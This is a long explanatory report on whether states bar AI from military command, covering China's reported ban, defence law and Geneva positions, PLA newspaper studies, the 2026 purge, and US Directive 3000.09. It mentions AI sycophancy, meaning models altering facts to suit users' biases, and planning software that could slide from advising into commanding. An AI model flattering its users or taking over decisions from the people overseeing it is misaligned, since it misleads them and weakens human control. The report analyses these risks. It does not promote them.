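# National restrictions on AI in military command, and whether they hold in practice

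## What does it mean to bar AI from military command, and why would a state do it?

Restrictions on artificial intelligence in military command are rules by which a state keeps some part of the decision to use armed force in human hands. China reportedly forbids AI to lead its armed forces, the United States requires human judgment over the use of force, and some nuclear powers have promised that people will control any launch decision. The rules differ in scope, and some of these states are building systems that seem to conflict with them. In 2024 the journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built an AI commander, a system that itself chooses orders and issues them to forces, which in this case were simulated. The same report said that China forbids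 AI to lead its armed forces. Whether the system conflicts with the ban depends on what the ban covers, and therefore on what counts as command.

### How an order travels

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual, defines command as the authority a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". This authority belongs to an individual, who can delegate it to subordinates but stays accountable for what they do with it. According to the manual, command also depends on actions only human beings can perform. On that definition an AI commander is close to a contradiction in terms, since software has no rank and no court can try it. Command authority is the legal power to order forces to act, held by a person or body answerable for the order. A state therefore gives up very little by denying it to AI. Deciding who does the work that the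 authority covers is harder.

In the United States, the chain of command for operations goes from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, four-star officers who run operations around the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control of the military. Under US targeting doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the commander's headquarters then turns political guidance into objectives and a prioritized list of targets. Subordinate headquarters match forces to those targets and issue tasking orders, and units plan and carry out their missions. Each level makes the order more specific. In China, Chen writes, only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, can mobilize the PLA.

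People outside such a chain of command can still influence what it does. After the Second World War, the United States created the Joint Chiefs of Staff as an advisory body and deliberately gave it no power of command. But the service chiefs had administrative responsibilities for the commands in the field, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these allowed them to influence ongoing operations. Some ambiguity about who was in charge lasted until Congress rewrote the system in 1986. Software that drafts military plans might likewise gain influence over operations without being granted command.

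### One strike, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone picks up a vehicle that may be a mobile missile launcher. US doctrine divides the response into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means the force detects the vehicle, identifies it, proposes a strike, approves it, fires and assesses the result, keeping the vehicle under watch throughout.

A detected vehicle is only a possible target. Staff turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is, pin down its location and estimate how long it will stay within reach. If they lose track of it, they have to find it again. A rule could require a person to confirm the identification before anyone considers a weapon.

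Officers then prepare a proposal. They check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot), estimate the harm to civilians, work out which weapons would be suitable and recommend one option. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the proposal, and this is the most obvious step at which to require a human. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The 2018 doctrine already restricts machine decisions slightly at this step, because nobody may settle the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where a strike may harm civilians.

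After approval, headquarters sends the engagement order. Those who will fire must receive and understand it, and they keep checking the target's identity until the strike. A rule could require that a human pull the trigger, or only that a human be able to call off the attack. Sensors then show the damage, and this assessment informs the next approval, since a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, worry about the assessment in particular, because if the data systems that shaped the decision also report its effects, commanders infer what happened instead of observing it.

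The steps are less orderly in practice than on paper. For fleeting targets, the doctrine advises making as many decisions as possible in advance, and a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps with much abbreviated approval. "A human approved the strike" may therefore mean that a general approved a type of target the previous week. It may also mean that a commander had about ninety seconds to authorize an AI recommendation, as in a scene in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. In that scene, the recommendation arrives at 02:47, the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise, and the model belongs to an ally.

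### Four things a rule can restrict

A rule may bar AI from holding command authority. It may instead require a human to approve each use of force, or to release each weapon (fire it or send it at a target). The widest rule would bar AI from giving advice. This would exclude decision-support systems, which sort information, propose targets or draft plans for a human who decides. The table applies each rule to two imagined systems.

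| Rule | Headquarters software proposes targets; an officer approves each one and a crew fires | A drone, once launched, picks and strikes its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans hold command authority | Allowed | Allowed: a human commander ordered the launch |
| A human approves each use of force | Allowed | Banned, unless approving the launch is enough |
| A human releases each weapon | Allowed | Banned, unless the launch counts as the release |
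| AI gives no advice on targets | Banned | Allowed |

The drone is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human action. A state can still use it and comply with a ban on AI command.

The same system can fall into different categories depending on its operating procedure. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement.

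Software at headquarters raises a different difficulty, because many rules apply to weapons and it can be unclear whether such software counts as one. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the lethal decision is increasingly made in the program that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones. They would count any such program as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Planning agents that propose whole courses of action are even harder to classify, and according to Just Security they do not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories.

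Advice can also gradually become command. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, imagine software that tracks units and proposes where to move them. One proposal shifts a maintenance unit between rear areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester sorting outputs by type would classify both as unit reassignments, although the second could decide the battle. A commander who lets the program carry out "routine" reassignments may have delegated both decisions. Richard and colleagues point out that even a program that only chooses which sensors to consult influences the decision, because it determines what the commander sees.

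### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of these rules usually describe the human's role in terms of a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop the system. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the action once it starts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches these to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons. The match is loose because, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) observed, the Pentagon's term "autonomous" also covers human-supervised weapons.

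These terms are useful, but they don't specify how closely a person supervises the weapon or which decisions that person makes. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a weapon with a person on the loop is effectively out of the loop when the supervision is very limited. A single weapon can also involve more than one loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless the state specifies which decision it means.

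### Reasons for a ban

Accountability is the argument most closely tied to the idea of command. A society lets commanders order killing on the understanding that they will answer for it. Australian law makes a commander criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew of it, or was reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable measures. It is hard to say what recklessness would mean towards a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A 2012 Human Rights Watch study of autonomous weapons, summarized on Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report* page, argued that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the concern to software that only advises, where people and machines share the work and responsibility blurs. A military can reply that its commanders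 are answerable for everything their forces do, whatever they personally knew. That settles whom to blame, but it does less to show that the person blamed could have prevented the harm.

A state may also bar AI from command to keep political control of its army, a reason that would hold even if the AI never made a mistake. The PLA's governing principle is that "the Party commands the gun". If an AI also issued orders, whoever trained, updated or hacked it would gain some power over the army. There is a similar fear in democracies. Bondar and Mande, who want much more autonomy, insist that the military must own the software that directs its drones, so that no company's chief executive can interfere with it.

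Another reason to bar AI from command is that it can make errors nobody can explain or predict. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes his reason, which was that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Testing may not establish whether a system is reliable. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system will keep behaving as it did when tested, and found that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent that keeps a memory, for example, changes from one week to the next even if nobody alters it, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The finding rests on public documents and reasoning, without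 new experiments, and classified programs may do better.

The most serious reason to bar AI from military command is the risk of escalation. Human decisions take time, which leaders in a crisis can use to check a report or call the other side. If opposing AI systems responded directly to each other's moves, a false alarm could lead to a battle before any leader had decided to fight. The Arms Control Association reports in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* that many experts and governments fear that losing effective human control over nuclear weapons could lead to miscalculation.

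### The case against

One argument against barring AI from command is that if a person must study and approve every strike, the supply of trained people limits how much force an army can use, and a rival without the rule has no such limit. According to Bondar and Mande, drones now conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and one small attack drone can occupy three to six people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

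Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, and many crash when jamming cuts it. Under a rule that demands approval for every shot, the enemy knows to attack the radio link.

Another concern is that rivals will not hold back. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The example usually given is Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, but the evidence is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but elsewhere in the same paper they write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest.

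A moral argument supports the same conclusion. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defense institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who prefers a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise AI-enabled one is available accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel innocent. This is difficult to answer if the AI is more precise, but Richard and colleagues doubt that current tests can establish that for AI agents.

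The arguments on the two sides often concern different levels of the chain of command. Jamming is a reason to let a drone finish its attack alone, but it has almost no bearing on who should run a headquarters. A state can consistently allow autonomous drones while keeping human commanders, which is how Chen describes Chinese practice. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) develops a similar division, in which the commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the events that the machine must report, and the machine acts within those bounds. The tempo argument is harder to confine to drones, since the planning behind their attacks also has to keep up.

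### Three ways a rule can fail

A ban on AI command could fail in three ways. An army would openly breach it by connecting an AI commander to real units and letting it give them orders. The army would comply in form only if a general signed every order the system drafted without the time or information to judge them, since the general would not have the control that the rule was meant to secure. Political leaders could also revise the ban to let AI command drone units, after which this would no longer break any rule. A program that fights only simulated wars, like the one in the Chinese laboratory, involves none of these failures if the ban covers only real forces.

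An open breach may come to light through an incident or a leak. Purely formal compliance produces complete records, with a name beside every approval, so to detect it an outsider would need to know how long each person had to decide and how often they refused. Revising a rule usually produces a document, which outsiders can read if the state publishes it. In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. Revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it, and Bondar and Mande want this update to extend the directive to targeting software. A revision counts as failure only when it removes the human decision that the rule existed to protect.

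## What has China forbidden, and where is the rule written?

The claim that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces comes from the first sentence of Chen's report, which the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published in June 2024. Chen makes the claim in passing and cites no law, regulation or order for it. He supports it with the principle "The Party commands the gun" and the Central Military Commission's sole authority to mobilize the PLA. So the ban might be a written rule that he didn't cite, or it might be an inference from who is entitled to command.

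### A defence law without AI in it

The National Defence Law would be the natural place for a public statutory limit on AI in military command, but none of its 73 articles mentions AI in the full English text, China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*. The drafters had reason to consider the subject when the legislature last revised the law in December 2020. That year, China set 2027 as the date for faster progress on "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into all its functions, as Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*.

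The National Defense Law does specify which people command the armed forces. Article 21 puts the forces under the leadership of the Communist Party. Article 15 gives the Central Military Commission unified command of them and the power to set strategy, appoint and remove officers, and choose weapons. Article 16, a single sentence, adopts the "CMC Chairman responsibility system", which concentrates the Commission's authority in its chairman, Xi Jinping. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Updated National Defense Law* interprets the 2020 revision as reinforcing Xi's pre-eminence over an army that answers to the Party rather than the state.

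Chen is slightly wrong about mobilization. Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in the National People's Congress' own translation, the Congress' Standing Committee decides on national mobilization, the President issues the order, and the Commission commands the forces. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Xi is both President and chairman of the Commission. But the law illustrates the kind of provision behind the reported ban, which divides power among human officials and institutions. The slogan "The Party commands the gun", which goes back to Mao Zedong, was aimed at generals who might act on their own.

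No one appears to have cited a published Chinese law, regulation or order that names AI and forbids it to command. An unpublished one may exist, since Article 15 also lets the Commission issue its own military regulations and orders. On the public record, though, the ban is an inference from a constitutional principle.

### What the principle would and would not forbid

If only the Party may command the army, acting through the Commission, it does follow that a computer program has no authority to do so. The same reasoning excludes anyone else the Party has not authorized. But the principle covers who holds authority and does not limit how that person reaches a decision, so an officer who signs every order a program drafts is still commanding in the Party's name. The principle also does not define AI, specify a level of command or set a penalty.

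The principle that the Party commands the gun might even permit an AI commander. Suppose the Central Military Commission put a program that its own staff had trained and could switch off in charge of a drone brigade for the first hour of a war. The Party would still command the gun, perhaps more tightly than through a human commander who might hesitate or change sides. A ban meant to preserve political control would exclude only machines that the Party doesn't control, while a ban meant to keep someone answerable for each order would exclude the Party's own machines too. Without a written text, outsiders can't tell which rule China has, and Xi could switch between them without amending anything.

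Stokes expected China to hesitate to use AI for strategic and political decisions because the technology was immature and because Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, above all of nuclear weapons. The first reason weakens every year as the technology improves.

### Five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

China has published its restrictions on military AI mainly in diplomatic papers, which are about weapons. It submitted most of them to the expert group in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, before the group first met, China told a conference of the treaty's members that it supported a legally binding protocol. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, China's next position paper, in April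 2018, omitted that support and described the weapons very narrowly.

A few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only their use, so states could still develop and build them. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would still allow the contest, so the two announcements do not contradict each other.

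The 2018 paper listed five features of the weapons in question, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes at length. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five almost word for word, called weapons with all five "unacceptable", and proposed that states consider prohibiting them. A weapon that lacks even one feature falls outside the proposed prohibition.

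| Feature | What it means in the 2022 paper | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone that an operator can redirect in flight |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the operation once it starts | A drone with an abort command |
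| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that homes only on radar transmitters |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed after testing |

This ban would cover very few weapons, and China would give up almost nothing by accepting it. An army has no use for a weapon that it can't stop and that kills regardless of target, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The paper also introduces its list of features with the words "include but not limited to", so China could add a sixth requirement, which would narrow the ban further.

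The same paper defines "acceptable" weapons as those that may have a high degree of autonomy but are always under human control, comply with the law of war, and can be suspended by a person at any time. This standard is stricter than merely not being "unacceptable", so some weapons fall into neither category. One example is a drone that attacks only radars but that nobody can recall once jamming has cut its radio link. Its ability to discriminate between targets keeps it from being "unacceptable", but it isn't "acceptable" either because nobody can suspend it. China's paper leaves such cases open and lets each country decide on its own measures.

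The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako, reaches a similar conclusion. Mako argues that a weapon must meet all five criteria to be covered, which leaves out a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing. For those weapons, he thinks the standard is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop. China was still using these criteria in the 2025 talks. It says it will support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", and in November 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution calling for urgent work towards one.

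In its 2022 paper, China asks that the talks cover only "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". For the question of command, this limit matters more than the five features. A program that runs at a headquarters and gives orders to brigades carries no payload, so an AI commander would fall outside China's proposal even if every state adopted it in full.

### "Human primacy"

Outside the talks on autonomous weapons, China has written more broadly about military AI, but no more precisely. These texts are declaratory policy, meaning a state's public statements of what it will or will not do, whether or not they are legally binding. The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents its commitments as advice to all countries. "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control",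 countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and humans are to bear final responsibility. The ministry does not explain which systems are relevant. An obligation to make efforts is also weaker than the 2022 standard, under which a human must be able to suspend the weapon. The position paper has no passage on command.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, adds that "human primacy must be upheld" and that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of wars. But the operative sentence is again about weapons rather than command, requiring that "all relevant weapons systems" be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". An AI acting with the Commission's authorization would not obviously violate that requirement.

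On nuclear forces the white paper is more definite. It describes a highly centralized command in which units act in strict compliance with the Commission's orders. This restricts the units, while the passage leaves open what advice the Commission itself may take from software. (Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden on human control of nuclear use is a separate promise.)

The official Chinese remark closest to addressing AI in command was about the United States. In March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang criticized "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power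 over life and death. His criticism extends beyond weapons to the decisions behind them. But he was criticizing a rival and did not set a limit for the PLA, and "excessively" implies that some AI influence is acceptable.

### What the army tells itself

The clearest Chinese statements that humans must command appear in the *PLA Daily*, the Commission's official newspaper. Jaehwan Lim, who studies Chinese politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, counted them in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). He started with more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and then searched their full text for combinations of terms and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human, not a machine,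 the final decision or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

By this measure, 45 articles affirmed the commander's final authority in 2018 and 153 did so in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Much of the rise comes from the newspaper's growing interest in AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share containing the assurance rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the assurance became only slightly more common among them. The figures support the more modest conclusion that the newspaper did not drop the assurance as its enthusiasm for AI grew.

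Keyword counts could also include articles that merely described an American debate about the human in the loop, along with those that argued for the principle. Lim did not classify articles by hand, and he asks readers to treat the numbers as a record of how often certain framings appear in the newspaper, not as a close reading of each article.

Writers in the newspaper defend human command for a different reason than Chen did. A 2025 article argues that AI can't settle who holds command authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim found that articles defended human command in operational language, about commanders and battlefields, well over twenty times as often as in the language of Party control. Taken at face value, the operational argument makes the rule stricter, because it would exclude an AI commander even if the Party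 controlled it. Lim warns against reading the ratio too literally, since in the PLA an argument about professional responsibility can also serve a political purpose by protecting officers' standing against both algorithms and politicians.

Lim describes all this as evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment". Nothing appears in the *PLA Daily* without authorization, so the articles don't show what officers privately believe. They do show a position that the institution has approved repeatedly for more than eight years and has never withdrawn. This makes them somewhat useful for tracking whether the rule is changing, because if the PLA began to give AI command authority, either the articles would have to change or the gap between them and practice would widen. However, the articles create no duty that an officer could breach, and no court could enforce them.

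Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun's column *Can AI Be a Good Company Commander?* (August 5, 2026) is typical of these articles. It describes soldiers in the 77th Group Army who joked that if AI could direct battles, they would no longer need a company commander. The company's Party branch responded with a role-playing exercise about a forced march through mountains, in which exhausted soldiers ask for ten minutes' rest. The "AI commander", bound to preset algorithms, checks their vital signs, finds that they have not reached their physical limits and orders them on. The human commander lets them rest for a few minutes and tells them about a famous march by Chinese troops in the Korean War. The soldiers conclude that AI can calculate firepower and plan routes, but that it will never tuck in a soldier's blanket at night or take responsibility in a crisis.

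The organizers rigged the exercise by making the machine obtuse, and the account is a morale story about one company, not doctrine. But its lesson matches the official position that AI is a tool for assisting decisions and "cannot replace us as decision-makers". The company's instructor, the officer responsible for political work, played the human commander and delivered this lesson. His arguments were about comradeship and duty, but he made them as the Party's representative in the unit, which is the overlap that Lim warns about.

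### Dissenting voices

Lim reports that the idea of AI taking the commander's place gets almost no support in the *PLA Daily*. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, found more varied views in a smaller set of articles. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) covers all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, 40 of which discussed AI in military decision-making. Some writers expected AI to first answer a commander's questions about past wars, then write whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. One argument was that AI had already beaten most human candidates in the American bar exam and stood a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

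Other articles in Takagi's set insisted that humans would remain supreme on the battlefield, but several based this on the limits of current computers. The phrase "for the foreseeable future" makes their claim a prediction, which will no longer hold if the technology improves enough. Responsibility is a firmer basis, because a program that plans better still can't be held responsible. The two studies can both be right, because Lim counted articles about who should hold authority, while some of the articles in Takagi's set predicted what machines would be able to do. Lim's method would also miss a writer who expected AI to dominate decisions but didn't discuss who would be responsible.

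Syzov (2026), in *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars*, a Ukrainian news report, describes two articles from the same issue of *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. In one, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University calls for algorithms to produce optimal plans and for AI to automate decision-making in real time. In the other, scholars take the milder view that people and machines should make decisions together. Xi has pushed for more AI without addressing who decides. Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, reports that in July 2026 he told the army to "gradually build an intelligent military system".

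A *PLA Daily* article of December 2026 suggests that the rule needs defending inside the army. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan's *Effectively Harnessing Intelligence While Embracing It* (2026) warns that some commanders easily come to depend on algorithms and even let AI make the final, life-and-death decision. Sun and Li want a human to be the last and most important gate. They also write that if a system issues instructions during an operation that conflict with the plan, a human should step in at once and "take back" the authority to decide. The phrase "take back" suggests that they accept a machine will sometimes hold that authority for a while, under a commander's supervision. That position is much looser than a ban on AI leading forces.

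### The purge of the Commission

On January 24, 2026, China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, and he had spent his career in discipline inspection, the Party's internal policing. Nobody had replaced Liu when Lim wrote in August.

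Lim argues that the stated rule is under strain because the leadership has removed its most experienced commanders while investing heavily in AI, after years in which the army's own newspaper has insisted that machines can't replace commanders. In a *Foreign Affairs* article on Chinese procurement that Lim discusses, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul suggest that Xi may want AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. If so, Lim writes, the leadership is imposing on the PLA something that the PLA publicly rejects.

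This argument has a gap, because the assurance Lim counted is only that a human decides. An inexperienced general meets that requirement as well as a veteran does, so Xi can empty the Commission without breaking the rule. The purge does threaten the rule's purpose. A newly promoted officer who has never run a large operation is less able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear may prefer to sign what the system recommends so that he can blame it afterwards. The army would then keep the rule in form only. That's plausible, but Lim's evidence, which consists of articles and vacancies, does not show how any officer has treated a machine's advice.

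Lim's argument about data is stronger. A decision-support system that draws on readiness reports, personnel files and supply records is only as reliable as the people who write them. If purges teach officers to report what the leader wants to hear, the system will turn their false reports into what looks like objective analysis. Lim sensibly adds that systems that work from sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed, because inflated readiness reports aren't among their main inputs. The danger is greatest in the headquarters tools that would be most useful to a leader who distrusts his generals.

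The PLA is aware of the separate parts of this problem. Lim found some 340 articles linking AI to data quality, and the annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. New disciplinary regulations, which the Commission issued at the end of 2025, warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article that connected the pressure to misreport with the data on which military AI depends. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a June 2026 article in the newspaper that called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. That article attributes the flattery to the models, which is safer to print than attributing it to frightened officers.

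Lim offers two explanations for the silence and does not choose between them. Chinese officers may not have seen the connection, or they may see it but be unable to publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. He argues that the silence is damaging even in the second case, because an army can't openly debate or train against a problem its press can't mention. That may be too strong, since officers could discuss it in classified channels, which a study of a newspaper would miss.

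### How lasting is the damage?

Nobody outside the leadership knows why Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were purged. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization. Lim summarizes three analysts who disagree about how the purge will affect the army. Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have taken over but will lack the standing to contradict Xi if he is too optimistic about a war. Rob Pierce thinks the system will always generate reasons for another purge, and he predicts that officers will script exercises and inflate reports to avoid visible failure. Christopher Nye thinks the loss of the army's informal networks will isolate officers from one another and cut Xi off from reality.

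If Wuthnow is right, experienced people will again fill the posts where they are supposed to check the machine, although they may still not dare to disagree with a recommendation that Xi likes. If Pierce or Nye is right, filling the posts won't help much, because the reports reaching the generals and their software will stay unreliable.

Lim thinks Xi is content to leave the Commission's seats empty. Either Xi accepts the harm to readiness in exchange for loyalty, or he regards the Commission as increasingly ceremonial because the chairman responsibility system already routes operational authority through him and his personal staff. Lim pointed out in August that the Party's Central Committee could refill the Commission in a single meeting. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that the committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo,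 the Party's top governing body, but that he remained the Commission's only member besides Xi. This fits Lim's view. Mingda Qiu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Wu that the anti-corruption drive "is here to stay", which is closer to Pierce's view.

Below the top ranks, some evidence supports Wuthnow. In August newly promoted full generals took charge of key commands, though CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) noted that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. By November observers could identify new chiefs of the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that they did so from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing.

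## What do US rules require, and what do they leave open?

The United States forbids neither autonomous weapons nor AI in command. Its main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, is an internal Pentagon order on how to design, test and approve weapons that act by themselves. The Congressional Research Service says US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use such weapons, contrary to several news reports that described the directive as a ban. It adds that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has any. Unlike China's reported ban on AI command, the directive is public and defines its terms, so outsiders can work out what it would and would not prohibit.

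Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the most recent public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the update was due because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

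### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only against individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still act on its own to find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

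Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what a specific target group is. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is one example, but a model of tank doesn't qualify. So an officer who sends a drone after the six tanks now crossing a bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer sends the same drone, running the same software, to destroy any tank of that model within a ten-kilometre square, the drone selects its own targets and counts as autonomous.

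The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS, an American science policy group, quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition refers only to an "operator", but an AI system still can't fill that role because the new text defines an operator as a person.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level, and a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it does not require manual control.

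Suppose a commander knows how a drone behaves, sends it into an area that holds only enemy armour and limits its mission to thirty minutes. The commander has arguably exercised human judgment over every strike that follows, even though nobody approves the strikes individually. The standard thus lets the Pentagon accept a human decision at launch alone.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without one. But *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

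The flexibility has a reasonable justification. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while the planners of a raid may have days, so any fixed amount of human involvement would be impossible for the crew or trivial for the planners. But the flexibility also makes it hard to say what would violate the standard. An official who approves a weapon with very little human involvement can call that level appropriate, and an outsider has no measure for disputing it. The word "allow" weakens the requirement further, since a weapon can allow judgment that its users never exercise. The directive separately requires the people who authorize or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

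Some of the directive's other requirements are more exact, and engineers can test them. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. The controls must show operators what the system will do and how to switch its functions off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The directive also says that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so the Pentagon accepts some unintended attacks in order to have the weapon.

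### The senior review

Before the military develops an autonomous weapon, and again before it fields one, three senior officials must approve it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
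| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Training, controls and doctrine have demonstrated it |
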